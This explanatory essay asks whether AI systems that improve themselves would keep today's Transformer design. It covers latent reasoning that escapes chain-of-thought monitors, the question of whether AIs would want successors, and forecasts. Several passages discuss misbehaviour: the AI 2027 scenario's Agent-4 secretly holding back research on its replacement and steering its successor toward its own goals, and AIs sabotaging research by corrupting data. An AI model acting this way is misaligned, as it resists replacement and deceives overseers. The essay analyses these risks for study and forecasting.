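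This is a long way from AI research. But V-JEPA 2 is a real alternative to text prediction, and since it is a Transformer that learns by gradient descent, it shows that a new learning method doesn't require a new kind of network. Much of what engineers know about training LLMs would carry over. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build such world models. That month, Lucas Maes, Quentin Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, presented LeWorldModel, a JEPA with 15 million weights that trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. The chip is about as modest as the one Byrnes has in mind, but the tasks are simple exercises in moving and pushing things.

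Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the gap is in generalisation instead. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared an LLM to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learned every standard trick. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and has the better career. Sutskever thinks current training lacks something like the second student's talent. He suspects that part of this talent is a robust internal sense of how well things are going, which people get from emotions and which lets them correct course long before they finish a task.

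Sutskever expects LLMs to keep improving but still lack something important, and he estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but wouldn't discuss them, so his company is hard to assess from outside. Neither it nor AMI Labs has publicly shown a system that competes with the leading LLMs at research.

The three critics agree that LLMs lack something but disagree about what it is. Byrnes points to the learning algorithm of the cortex, LeCun to prediction and planning in the physical world, and Sutskever to generalisation. They also disagree about the resources needed. Sutskever's company has raised about $3 billion, which suggests he isn't looking for something that fits on a gaming chip, though he has said that research needs much less computation than the largest training runs.

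### Could language models be enough?

The case against all three is that LLMs keep doing what critics said they couldn't. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text spells it out. Within about a year, LLMs were answering such questions correctly. *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026) describes a more recent case. Less than a week after news of the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told Häggström that AI has no genuine creativity, because no AI has come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström thinks critics have never moved the goalposts so frantically.

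Many claimed limits have been refuted, which is good reason to distrust the next confident "never", including Byrnes's. But those limits could be refuted because they named definite tasks, and RL trains on definite tasks with checkable answers. Byrnes, LeCun and Sutskever now mostly emphasize abilities that are harder to test, such as running an open-ended project for years or learning a new job from a little experience. The weights of today's models stay fixed after training, so what a model learns at work lasts only as long as its context or the notes in its harness. Better notes or more frequent retraining may be enough, but nobody has yet shown this for either one at the scale of Byrnes's billion-dollar company.

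A middle position is that ordinary neural networks could learn as efficiently as people if developers trained them differently. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes training very large networks with a very high learning rate, so that the weights change a lot at every step. These large changes push the network out of narrow solutions that fit only its training examples, until it reaches a broad one that generalises. The network would memorise little and perform poorly "up until the end". This is a change of degree 2 on the scale used here, but from outside it would look much like Byrnes's sudden break, because the half-trained versions would give hardly any sign of how well the final one would perform.

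Size alone can't close the gap with human learning if present scaling laws hold. The Chinchilla law, from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, gives the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N and D again stand for weights and data, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. When developers divide their computation in the best way, the term for size is about 0.82 times the term for data. An infinitely large network would remove the first term, so the second could grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss got any worse. With the published value of 0.28 for β, that permits 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. The gap between a child and an LLM is a factor of 100,000 or more. The catapulting proposal would therefore have to break the present law by changing how the network learns, and it has no demonstration at scale.

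None of this settles whether LLMs can become superintelligent on their own, but they don't have to do that to start recursive self-improvement. They only need to be good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing. A system can discover a method that it doesn't use itself, as people have done with every AI so far. The designs that AI systems have discovered so far are variations on human ones, and those searches mostly kept text prediction fixed. Few people have asked an AI like the one that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis to look for a different way to learn.

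## Would AI researchers choose different designs from human ones?

People settled on today's AI designs when skilled researchers were scarce, had to understand one another's work, and could test ideas only on the chips and software they already had. AI researchers would be plentiful and could work with designs that no person can follow. Both changes make unfamiliar designs more likely. But AI researchers would use the same chips, wait just as long for training runs, and work for the same companies, all of which favors current designs. They might also have goals of their own and avoid building a successor that would act against those goals.

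### When research labor is cheap

LLMs learn law through gradient descent on legal texts, which takes a lot of computation but little expert teaching. This makes sense while an hour of expert work costs far more than the chip time that can replace it. If AI makes expert work very cheap, other methods could become worthwhile. For example, a team of LLMs could write a law module by hand, or teach another system law by adjusting its weights and components directly and checking the effect of each adjustment.

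This idea comes from Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, although a 2026 footnote quotes him as saying today's architectures "will continue to be optimal" when labor is plentiful. The quotation is probably missing a "not", because the footnote is attached to the example of the individually taught system, which would depart from today's architectures.

Hand-built AI has a poor record. In 1984 Douglas Lenat, the creator of Eurisko, began Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical rules. It took more than a thousand person-years, and LLMs that learned from ordinary text now handle everyday questions far better than Cyc does. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking at 50 times human speed. They could do a thousand person-years of work in about 35 minutes, so the amount of labor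 would no longer be a reason to avoid projects like Cyc.

The expense of expert labor might not have been the main reason that methods built on human knowledge failed, though. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2019 that in chess, Go, speech and vision, these methods had repeatedly lost to methods that could use more computation. This was partly because computation got cheaper every year and experts didn't, a difference that AI labor would remove. But Sutton also thought that the world is too complicated to write down and that built-in knowledge gets in the way of later progress. Cheap labor alone wouldn't solve either problem.

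AI researchers run on the same kind of chips as their experiments, so their labor also uses computing power. In June 2027 of the scenario, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 AI researchers and 25% for experiments. By September, 300,000 faster copies, equivalent to 15 million people, speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they don't have enough computing power to test their ideas. These numbers are guesses, but a company in roughly this position would have plenty of AI labor and too little computing power to test all the ideas it produced. It would make sense to analyse each design at length before training it, which could uncover good designs that a human team wouldn't have had time to work out.

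The spare labor could equally go into the present design, since there is always more training data to write, check and sort. In *AI 2027*, one generation of AI researchers fills three data centres and produces synthetic training data, and the next builds training tasks. All of this is degree 2 work. Spare labor leads to a new design only if an hour of hand-building improves a system more than an hour spent on its data, and nobody has measured that for AI workers.

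### Designs that people can't follow

A human team needs a design that it can explain in a paper, divide among colleagues and repair when something breaks. The Transformer meets these needs well because it mostly repeats one kind of layer. AI researchers with better memories could manage a network in which every layer is different and thousands of special cases interact. AIDE² has already evolved a harness somewhat like this, on a small scale.

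Complicated designs have drawbacks for AI researchers too. Every special case is another place for a bug, and chips are fastest when they repeat the same operation many times. An AI might even prefer a simpler design than ours. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI trained by gradient descent might work out how to build "a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself". People have wanted such a system for decades but haven't built a capable one. It would be more useful to an AI that wanted to improve itself than it is to people, because the AI could then edit its own weights as easily as AIDE² edits code.

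### Reasoning without words

The change most likely to make successors hard for people to read is also quite a small change to the network. Within a single step, an LLM passes its internal numbers from the first layer to the last. If it needs more steps of reasoning than it has layers, it has to write a token and read it back in. (Attention gives later tokens access to earlier internal states, but it never passes results from a higher layer down to a lower one.) With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most

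log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

If a model's internal state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as a token. A model that fed this state back to its first layer could reason at length without putting its reasoning into words. *AI 2027* calls such reasoning "neuralese", and researchers usually call it latent reasoning.

The full 65,536 bits would rarely be usable, because small differences between the numbers get lost in noise. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore counts only the effective precision of each number. Even with one useful bit per number, the state in this example could hold about 250 times as much as a token. This is only an upper limit, and the model would still have to learn to use that capacity during training.

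An early test had mixed results. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, which feeds a model's last internal state directly back in as its next input. They trained a version of GPT-2 to reason this way. On a set of logic puzzles that require planning, it got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for the same model with written reasoning, and took less than a third as many steps. On school mathematics problems it did worse, getting 34.1% right compared with 42.9% with written reasoning.

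*The Latent Space* (2026) surveys this research. Some methods compress a written chain of reasoning into a few internal states, while others revise a thought repeatedly in internal form, explore several lines of reasoning at once, or extend the approach to images. The survey calls the move away from written reasoning "a fundamental paradigm change". On the scale used here it is smaller, a degree 2 or 3 change to the network diagram, because Coconut started from an ordinary trained Transformer and kept its weights. But someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning would lose more than in a switch from attention to Mamba layers, which leaves the written reasoning in place.

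Monitors would need other tools. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes two. One is a probe, a small classifier trained to look for signs of a given property in the model's internal states. The other translates those states back into text. In one experiment the paper cites, a probe detected misaligned reasoning even when the model's answers looked fine. That model was Coconut-style and had a planted fault, so the experimenter knew what to look for, but someone monitoring a real successor wouldn't.

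The main obstacle to latent reasoning is that it makes training slow. When an ordinary Transformer trains on the sentence "This is an example", it can predict every word at the same time, because the text already supplies the input for each prediction. If each position also needs an internal state from the one before it, the model has to work through the sentence in order. A passage of 1,000 tokens would then take 1,000 steps, one after another, and most of the chip would sit idle.

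*AI 2027* guessed that this was why no leading company, as far as its authors knew, had used the method in a frontier model by 2025. It expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks by April 2027, as techniques improve and later training takes up a larger share of the total. The shift toward later training is a plausible reason, because a model in RL already writes its answers one token at a time and has less parallelism to lose. Outsiders can't be sure whether the newest models use the method. The scenario also allows that AI systems might instead develop an efficient artificial language that people can't read, learn to hide messages in ordinary English, or keep reasoning in mostly honest English. The last outcome would make the story "importantly different and more optimistic".

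### Chips and software favor the present design

The training cost of latent reasoning is one example of how existing hardware and software influence which designs succeed. In 2020 Sara Hooker, then at Google, used the phrase "hardware lottery" for the way a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best idea. The Transformer benefited from this because its parallel training suits graphics chips, while the LSTM's token-by-token reading doesn't. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described how capsule networks, an image-recognition design that Geoffrey Hinton championed, ran badly because their operations didn't match the ones that engineers had already tuned.

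New designs are at a further disadvantage because their code has had less time to be optimized. If the code for attention reaches 60% of a chip's theoretical speed and the first version of a new layer reaches 20%, the new layer has to learn three times as much from each operation to match attention in the same time. When AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, it made it harder for every design without attention to compete.

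AI researchers could get rid of much of the software problem. Human specialists take a long time to write fast code for a new layer, but the result is easy to measure, so AI agents should be good at it. They could then compare new designs with old ones on nearly equal terms. They couldn't do the same for the chips, which take years to design and manufacture. An AI choosing a design for next month needs one that does well on the chips it has, which are built for multiplying large matrices. Many designs still qualify, since V-JEPA 2 and the linear attention layers all run on ordinary graphics chips, but this counts against more brain-like designs, in which sparse signals arrive at irregular times.

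In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that frontier companies "won't risk pursuing" an alternative to LLMs as long as LLMs keep getting better with scale. New paradigms have mattered in the past, he says, because they let scaling continue after an older one stopped improving with scale. If scaling LLMs stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried proposals they already had, after which progress would resume.

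Abundant AI labor only partly weakens this argument. A company could assign thousands of AI researchers to unfashionable ideas without taking any of its best people off the main project. But small trials can be misleading, and a fair test uses computing power that could have gone into the next model. In *AI 2027*, a shortage of computing power leads the company in the story to train its existing model with almost continuous RL instead of starting new giant training runs, so at that point a very large amount of AI research serves to prolong the use of one network.

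The cost of testing would stop mattering if Byrnes is right that a far better learning method needs only a few chips.

### The cost of training from scratch

A new network design also usually requires another pre-training run of about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this retraining would slow a self-improvement loop. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the paper a rough note.

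The first estimate starts from Forethought's best guess that, once AI has fully automated research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress itself doubles. If every round also includes a training run, the run has to get twice as fast too. The developer can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time. That makes six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally larger in the extreme case where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, because the loop then needs two.

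Forethought then built a simple simulation, which starts when AI research has just become fully automatic and software efficiency is doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. Without retraining, the time until the model's equations reach infinity is approximately

N × d / ln 2

where N is the number of software doublings that double the pace, and d is the first doubling time. With N at 3 and d at 1.2 months, this gives about five months. (Real progress would reach some other limit first, but the figure is a convenient measure of speed.) The table adds retraining, with the first run lasting either 30 or 100 days.

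| Doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, a much larger effect than the 20% estimate. The results differ because the 20% estimate assumes that developers shorten training runs gradually as progress speeds up, whereas the simulation assumes that automation arrives suddenly, while runs still take one or three months. Forethought concludes that retraining wouldn't stop the loop from accelerating, but that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs have already become shorter or improvements that need no retraining are large. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation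 cause a software intelligence explosion?*, also think that workarounds could keep a runaway loop going despite long training runs and expensive experiments.

Retraining affects what successors look like as well as how fast they arrive. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" for how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. The loops he lists include editing a harness, adjusting the weights, creating a new pre-training process and making new chips. Suppose each harness edit takes a day and improves a system by 1%. If the gains compound, 100 days of edits make the system 2.7 times as good, and a new design that takes 100 days to train has to beat that. Harness edits would run into diminishing returns well before then, but a developer in a hurry has good reason to start with them.

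Ord also expects the generation time to stop falling eventually, since no sequence of improvements can make training instantaneous. Design changes would therefore always take longer than edits to a harness. But once a company has decided on a full training run, a large change to the design adds little to the wait. The time needed for retraining therefore limits how often the design changes more than how much it changes each time. A fast loop might produce many nearly identical successors, then one that is quite different, because the AI researchers had saved up their ideas for the next full run.

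The new network can learn from the old model's worked solutions and explanations, as many models already learn from others, and so reach the old model's level sooner. This would also make the new model answer much as the old one did. The two models could then have very different networks and still behave alike, at least on the kinds of task that the old model had demonstrated.

### Can an AI verify its successor?

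So far the AI researchers have just looked for the best design. An AI with goals of its own would also have to consider what its successor would do. Having goals here means only that the system reliably acts to bring about certain outcomes, and would keep doing so long enough for a successor to matter.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to describe such an agent mathematically. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* defines a tiling agent as one that approves building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They started with an agent that, like the Gödel machine, acts only on proof, and worked out why it couldn't trust its own copy.

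Let T be the axioms the agent reasons with and G its goal. The agent takes an action b only if it can prove from T that b leads to G. Suppose it considers building a child agent that follows the same rule.

1. The agent knows that whatever the child does, the child will have a proof from T that the action leads to G.
2. To approve the child in advance, the agent has to get from "T proves that b leads to G" to "b leads to G".
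3. It therefore needs to prove, inside T, that if T proves this statement, the statement is true.
4. Löb's theorem says that T can prove such a thing only about statements that it can already prove outright.

So the agent can approve the child only for actions that the agent could have proved good itself, and it gains nothing from the child being cleverer. The agent could instead give the child weaker axioms, which the agent can prove sound. But each generation then needs weaker axioms than the last, so a line of agents that starts with ten levels of strength runs out after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical ways around the obstacle, but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

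Language models don't need proofs to act, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop an LLM from building another LLM. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports Stuart Armstrong's observation that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches the first tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. These results use updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation.

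Their simplest theorem assumes that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it thinks, which they call fairness. For any policy that includes a self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behavior without one. Under fairness the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole policy in advance and never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't predict, as a parent must with a cleverer child.

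The fairness assumption matters even more for the question of resemblance, because it sets aside the usual reason for adopting a new architecture, which is that it computes faster or learns more than the old one. The theorems are about tiling a way of making decisions. An agent could keep its decision rule and goals through every generation while replacing its network, provided it could check that the new network still followed them. Similarly, Demski and colleagues leave out the hardware because it makes no difference as long as it runs the software faithfully.

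That check is the difficult part in practice, because an AI that can't read its own weights, let alone those of an untested design, would have to judge its successor by tests, as people do. It would know most about how its own kind of network behaves, which gives it some reason to choose a similar design. It would also have a reason to switch to a design that is easier to understand, if it could find one, because it could then inspect the successor's goals directly.

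### Would it build a successor at all?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would often decline to. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, starts from the usual reasons to think that advanced AI could be dangerous to people: a capable system can have almost any goal, it will tend to acquire resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to give it the right goals reliably. All three apply just as well when the creator is an AI. (Words such as "fear" are shorthand here for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

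An AI may find it no easier than people do to align a successor, even if it tries to copy its own goal into it. Salib gives two reasons. First, if the goal refers to the AI itself, as in "maximise the paper clips that I make", a successor with an exact copy of that goal would compete with the original. Second, training doesn't reliably produce the goal that the designer wrote down. In one experiment, an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so it learned to collect every key it could find. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

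Suppose a first AI, rewarded for making paper clips, has come to value bending metal. It trains a better successor with the same reward, but the successor finds that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The successor is better at making paper clips, but the first AI would regard it as a disaster because it doesn't value bending metal. The first AI can't copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that it can't read.

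If this argument is right, an AI that wanted to keep its goals would mostly confine itself to degree 1 changes. A new harness is the least likely to alter what the AI values, because it leaves the weights alone. Salib thinks that running the same system on faster hardware is also relatively safe, though a mind that runs much faster may come to act differently. But retraining can alter goals even when the network design stays the same, so the AI would be cautious about degree 2 changes as well as new architectures.

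Whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger, and align a successor with its own goals. Salib expects it to recognise the danger first, since most people can understand the risk but few can do frontier AI research. He expects alignment to come last, because few of the many ways to make a system more capable preserve its goals. AI progress would then level off at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were easier than he expects, AIs could improve themselves freely, but people would probably have solved it too.

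Salib wrote the first version of his paper in May 2023, when GPT-4 could already explain these risks but was poor at machine-learning research. Models have since taken on much of that research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and progress has sped up. This doesn't refute the prediction, which concerns AI that matches people in all areas. But current models understand the danger and do much of the work, so we might have expected some reluctance by now, and none has visibly slowed either company.

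One reply to Salib is that AIs may not care whether their successors share their goals. Salib assumes a system with lasting goals, but a model that only works to finish its current task loses nothing if the next model has different ones. Training and competition would also favor such models. If nine AIs out of ten refuse to build successors, the tenth still builds one, and its descendants take over the work. Salib answers that AIs could cooperate better than people, by showing each other their code or because they are copies of one another. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. But cooperation gets harder with every new developer, and a single capable system outside the agreement could still build a successor.

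A simpler reply is that people decide. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* writes that if AIs become able to improve themselves, "their makers will have them do it". Salib concedes that people could push AI past human level whatever AIs prefer. In today's companies, the AI doesn't own the chips or approve the training runs, so its goals can influence the design only through its advice and the quality of its work.

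AI researchers could have a lot of influence over their successors' designs. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-3 gains neuralese and a better way of learning from its own long attempts at a task. Agent-4 has the same pre-training setup as Agent-3, but more and better training after that. Agent-4 does most of the design work for Agent-5, which is to have "significant architectural differences" and is arguably a completely new paradigm, though it still uses neural networks. Agent-4's goals differ from its developers'. It secretly holds back on research that would lead to its own replacement, and plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's rules.

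AI 2027 compares predicting such a system to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. Its story is still a useful counterexample to the idea that an AI protecting its goals would also protect its architecture. Agent-4 holds back from changing the design only until it expects to control its successor's goals, and after that it has no reason to keep the old design.

If the AI researchers at a company in that position kept recommending small changes to the present network, the company would have trouble telling why. There might be no better design, small trials might have failed to reveal one, or the AI might be avoiding designs it couldn't control. The company could get some evidence by giving the same search to older models, or to models from other developers, and checking whether they recommend designs that its own model dismissed.

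## What do researchers and forecasters expect?

Forecasters mostly expect a Transformer to lead the field at the start of 2027, but they disagree about what comes later. Researchers at frontier companies tend to see a clear path from today's systems to automated AI research, while academics more often think it will first require a new idea. Hardly anyone has published a forecast of whether a self-improving AI's successors would share its design. Forecasts on the most closely related questions define a new paradigm in very different ways.

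### Company researchers and academics

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 25, seven had published relevant papers, eight came from workshops at machine-learning conferences, and ten came through recommendations and contacts in a training programme for AI safety researchers. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

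Most of the frontier-company researchers thought that incremental improvements would be enough to automate AI research. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new concepts to overcome. But a professor gave one of the clearest statements of the confident view, expecting AI to search through every choice that affects a model apart from its weights and seeing no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Such a search would mostly produce successors of degree 2, so automating research may not lead to a new architecture.

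A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce "groundbreaking paradigm shifting ideas", partly because nobody can identify such ideas in advance. Two other participants thought that having ideas was the easy part and that AI would struggle to pick out the good ones. Automated architecture search has also struggled to pick out good designs, since small trials are a poor guide to which ones will work at scale.

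One researcher at a frontier AI company thought there was "a bootstrapping level", a threshold of ability that a model must reach before it can improve without people. Above that threshold, human time would stop limiting progress. His toy test for this was whether a model can evaluate and rank its own answers, which models couldn't do until fairly recently. Passing that test can't be sufficient, though, because a model that judges its own work can keep accepting the same errors.

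People on each side had an explanation for the other side's views. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen AI progress quickly and earlier objections prove false. Company researchers also said that strong believers often leave academia to join them. More sceptical participants said that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The study had 25 volunteers, and one author decided how to group their answers into themes, so it is better evidence of why the two groups disagree than of how many people hold each view.

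Most respondents to a larger survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) were also sceptical. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in academia and 19% in companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that more than 60% expected AI to need symbolic components, such as explicit logical rules. Fortune (2025) contrasted the result with a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AGI could come as early as 2026.

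The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which themes to answer questions on, and only 31% chose the one on robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI theme attracted a similar share, about 150 people answered, and most of them presumably had a strong interest in the subject.

It is also unclear what respondents took "current approaches" to mean. The AAAI study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, as reasoning models were arriving. Someone who considered heavy use of reinforcement learning a new approach could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI to be a Transformer. Genewein and colleagues see a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough for human-level AI, but they class most of the missing pieces, including better memory and learning after deployment, as evolutions of the current paradigm. They expect a paradigm shift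 only when those evolutions reach their limits.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a newer survey that covers when AGI will arrive, but not how developers will build it. A panel answered the questions in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047.

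### Expectations that 2026 has overtaken

The same panel predicted METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

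Forecasts about mathematics were further off. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, fourteen years before 2040. Several panelists with low forecasts had argued that language models couldn't solve such a problem and that it would take entirely new architectures. Anthropic says every current frontier model is a Transformer, so that argument was probably wrong about the architecture as well as the date.

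Field and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds, and some of the milestones they collected now look close or already past:

- A frontier-company researcher was waiting for models to handle 40-hour tasks. He guessed that this would take five more doublings at about four months each, which points to spring 2027. By September 2026 OpenAI's models were completing well-defined research tasks of a few days, though that is the company's own description and not a METR measurement.
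- A professor in China named 10,000 lines of code, all correct. The first Riemann proof had 17 million lines, and the proof checker Lean accepted them. Most software has no such checker, so this doesn't show that a model could rewrite PyTorch without errors, which was the professor's example.
- A researcher at a nonprofit suggested a tenfold boost to AI researchers. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic is about that large, but Tadepalli attributes much of the company's acceleration to extra computing power.
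- The PhD student who doubted AI's ideas would change his mind if an AI proposed the next paradigm for post-training (the training that follows text prediction) and showed that it worked in a model with about 30 billion weights. No developer has announced anything like this. The RL algorithms that AI systems have designed so far are refinements of existing ones.

Skeptics of language models have mostly underestimated them, but the milestone that concerns a new paradigm is still open. Frontier companies might also keep such a result secret. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about deployment, half expected companies to keep their best AI systems for doing research for internal use.

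### How long do leading ideas last?

A forecaster can also estimate how long the present AI paradigm will last only from how long it has led so far. Scott Alexander does this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* to answer people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again.

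The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose an idea leads for T years in total, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere in that period. If the idea has already led for a years, the fraction a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The idea will lead for at least s more years if T is at least a + s, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + s). The chance of this is

P(leads for s more years) = a / (a + s)

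Setting the chance of survival to 75% gives s = a/3, so the idea has a 25% chance of being replaced within a third of its present age.

| Idea | Years in the lead | 25% chance of replacement within | 50% within | 90% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and LLMs (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 144 years |

Alexander concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs another advance as large as the Transformer or deep learning should still assign a 25% chance to getting it within three to five years. People who expect LLMs to become AGI often give similar dates.

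Using a longer record hardly changes the numbers. Suppose large changes arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that before looking at the record one would consider every order of magnitude for that rate equally likely. After n changes in T years, the chance of none in the next s years is then

(T / (T + s))^n

Alexander's formula is the special case for one change in *a* years. Two changes took over the whole field in the 17 years from 2010 to 2026, so the general formula gives a 28% chance of another within three years and 40% within five. Alexander's formula, applied to the Transformer alone, gives 25% and 36%.

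The choice of starting date matters more. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes human feedback in 2022 and chains of reasoning in 2024. Someone who regarded reasoning models as a new paradigm would set *a* to two years and get a 25% chance of the next paradigm within eight months. The formula does not determine which advances are large enough to count as a new starting date.

The formula also counts calendar years rather than research effort, which has grown quickly. If effort grew by 30% a year and discoveries got no harder, measuring the Transformer's age by research effort would move its 25% date from three years away to about one. Alexander replies that ideas get harder to find, and that in most fields growth in the number of researchers roughly cancels this out. He treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait because the field of AI has added researchers unusually fast,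 and AI systems will soon add to them.

He also expects little delay between a discovery and its full use. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. This argument is good if the new design runs well on the chips in those data centres, but much weaker otherwise.

Alexander's estimate is hard to reconcile with his other claim, that frontier companies won't risk pursuing alternatives while LLMs keep improving with scale. If that were true, the next architecture should take longer to arrive than past intervals suggest, at least until scaling stalls. But OpenAI is already looking for alternatives. The newsletter Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported in June 2026 that the company had hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original Transformer paper, to work on new architectures. According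 to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is betting on a new architecture that improves on the Transformer by as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM. Dubach also cites a proof that the computation attention requires must grow with the square of the text's length, unless an important conjecture in complexity theory is false. Faster code alone can't prevent that growth, so developers who want to avoid it need a different kind of layer or an approximation to attention.

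### The Frankle–Rush wager

AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will.

Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market, copies the bet. Frankle's side stood at 64% there in April 2026, up from 56% in August 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), the forecast for nearly the same question, written by will_aldred and elifland, rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% in February 2025 and 98% that November.

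With less than four weeks left, Frankle has all but won on any ordinary reading, since Anthropic states that all current frontier models use the Transformer. The gap between 64% and Metaculus's 98% is still odd. A looser definition can't explain the higher number, because Metaculus asked about "transformer models" without the "-like", which if anything is stricter. Small play-money stakes probably explain some of the gap, and traders may also have worried about how a judge would treat borderline designs.

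Those designs matter because the proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like". A Manifold trader asked Rush about mixtures of experts and reported his answer that they count as long as the experts are Transformers. Someone else asked about hybrids such as Jamba, but the page doesn't show an answer from Rush. Most of Jamba's layers are Mamba layers, so it isn't a Transformer by layer count, but it is at least Transformer-like if any use of attention is enough. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) includes hybrids among the possible challengers to pure attention. A leading hybrid model could therefore be evidence that the Transformer's dominance was ending and still win Frankle the bet.

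A very generous judge could even count a pure state-space model. Written out step by step, the running summary in such a model is

h = B·x(now) + A·B·x(1 step ago) + A²·B·x(2 steps ago) + …

A simple state-space layer computes a weighted sum over all earlier tokens, which is roughly what attention computes. The layer's weights depend only on how far back a token is, whereas attention sets its weights by comparing tokens. Mamba narrows the difference by letting the update depend on the current token. Rush could hardly have won his bet if "Transformer-like" covered every layer that blends tokens by a weighted sum.

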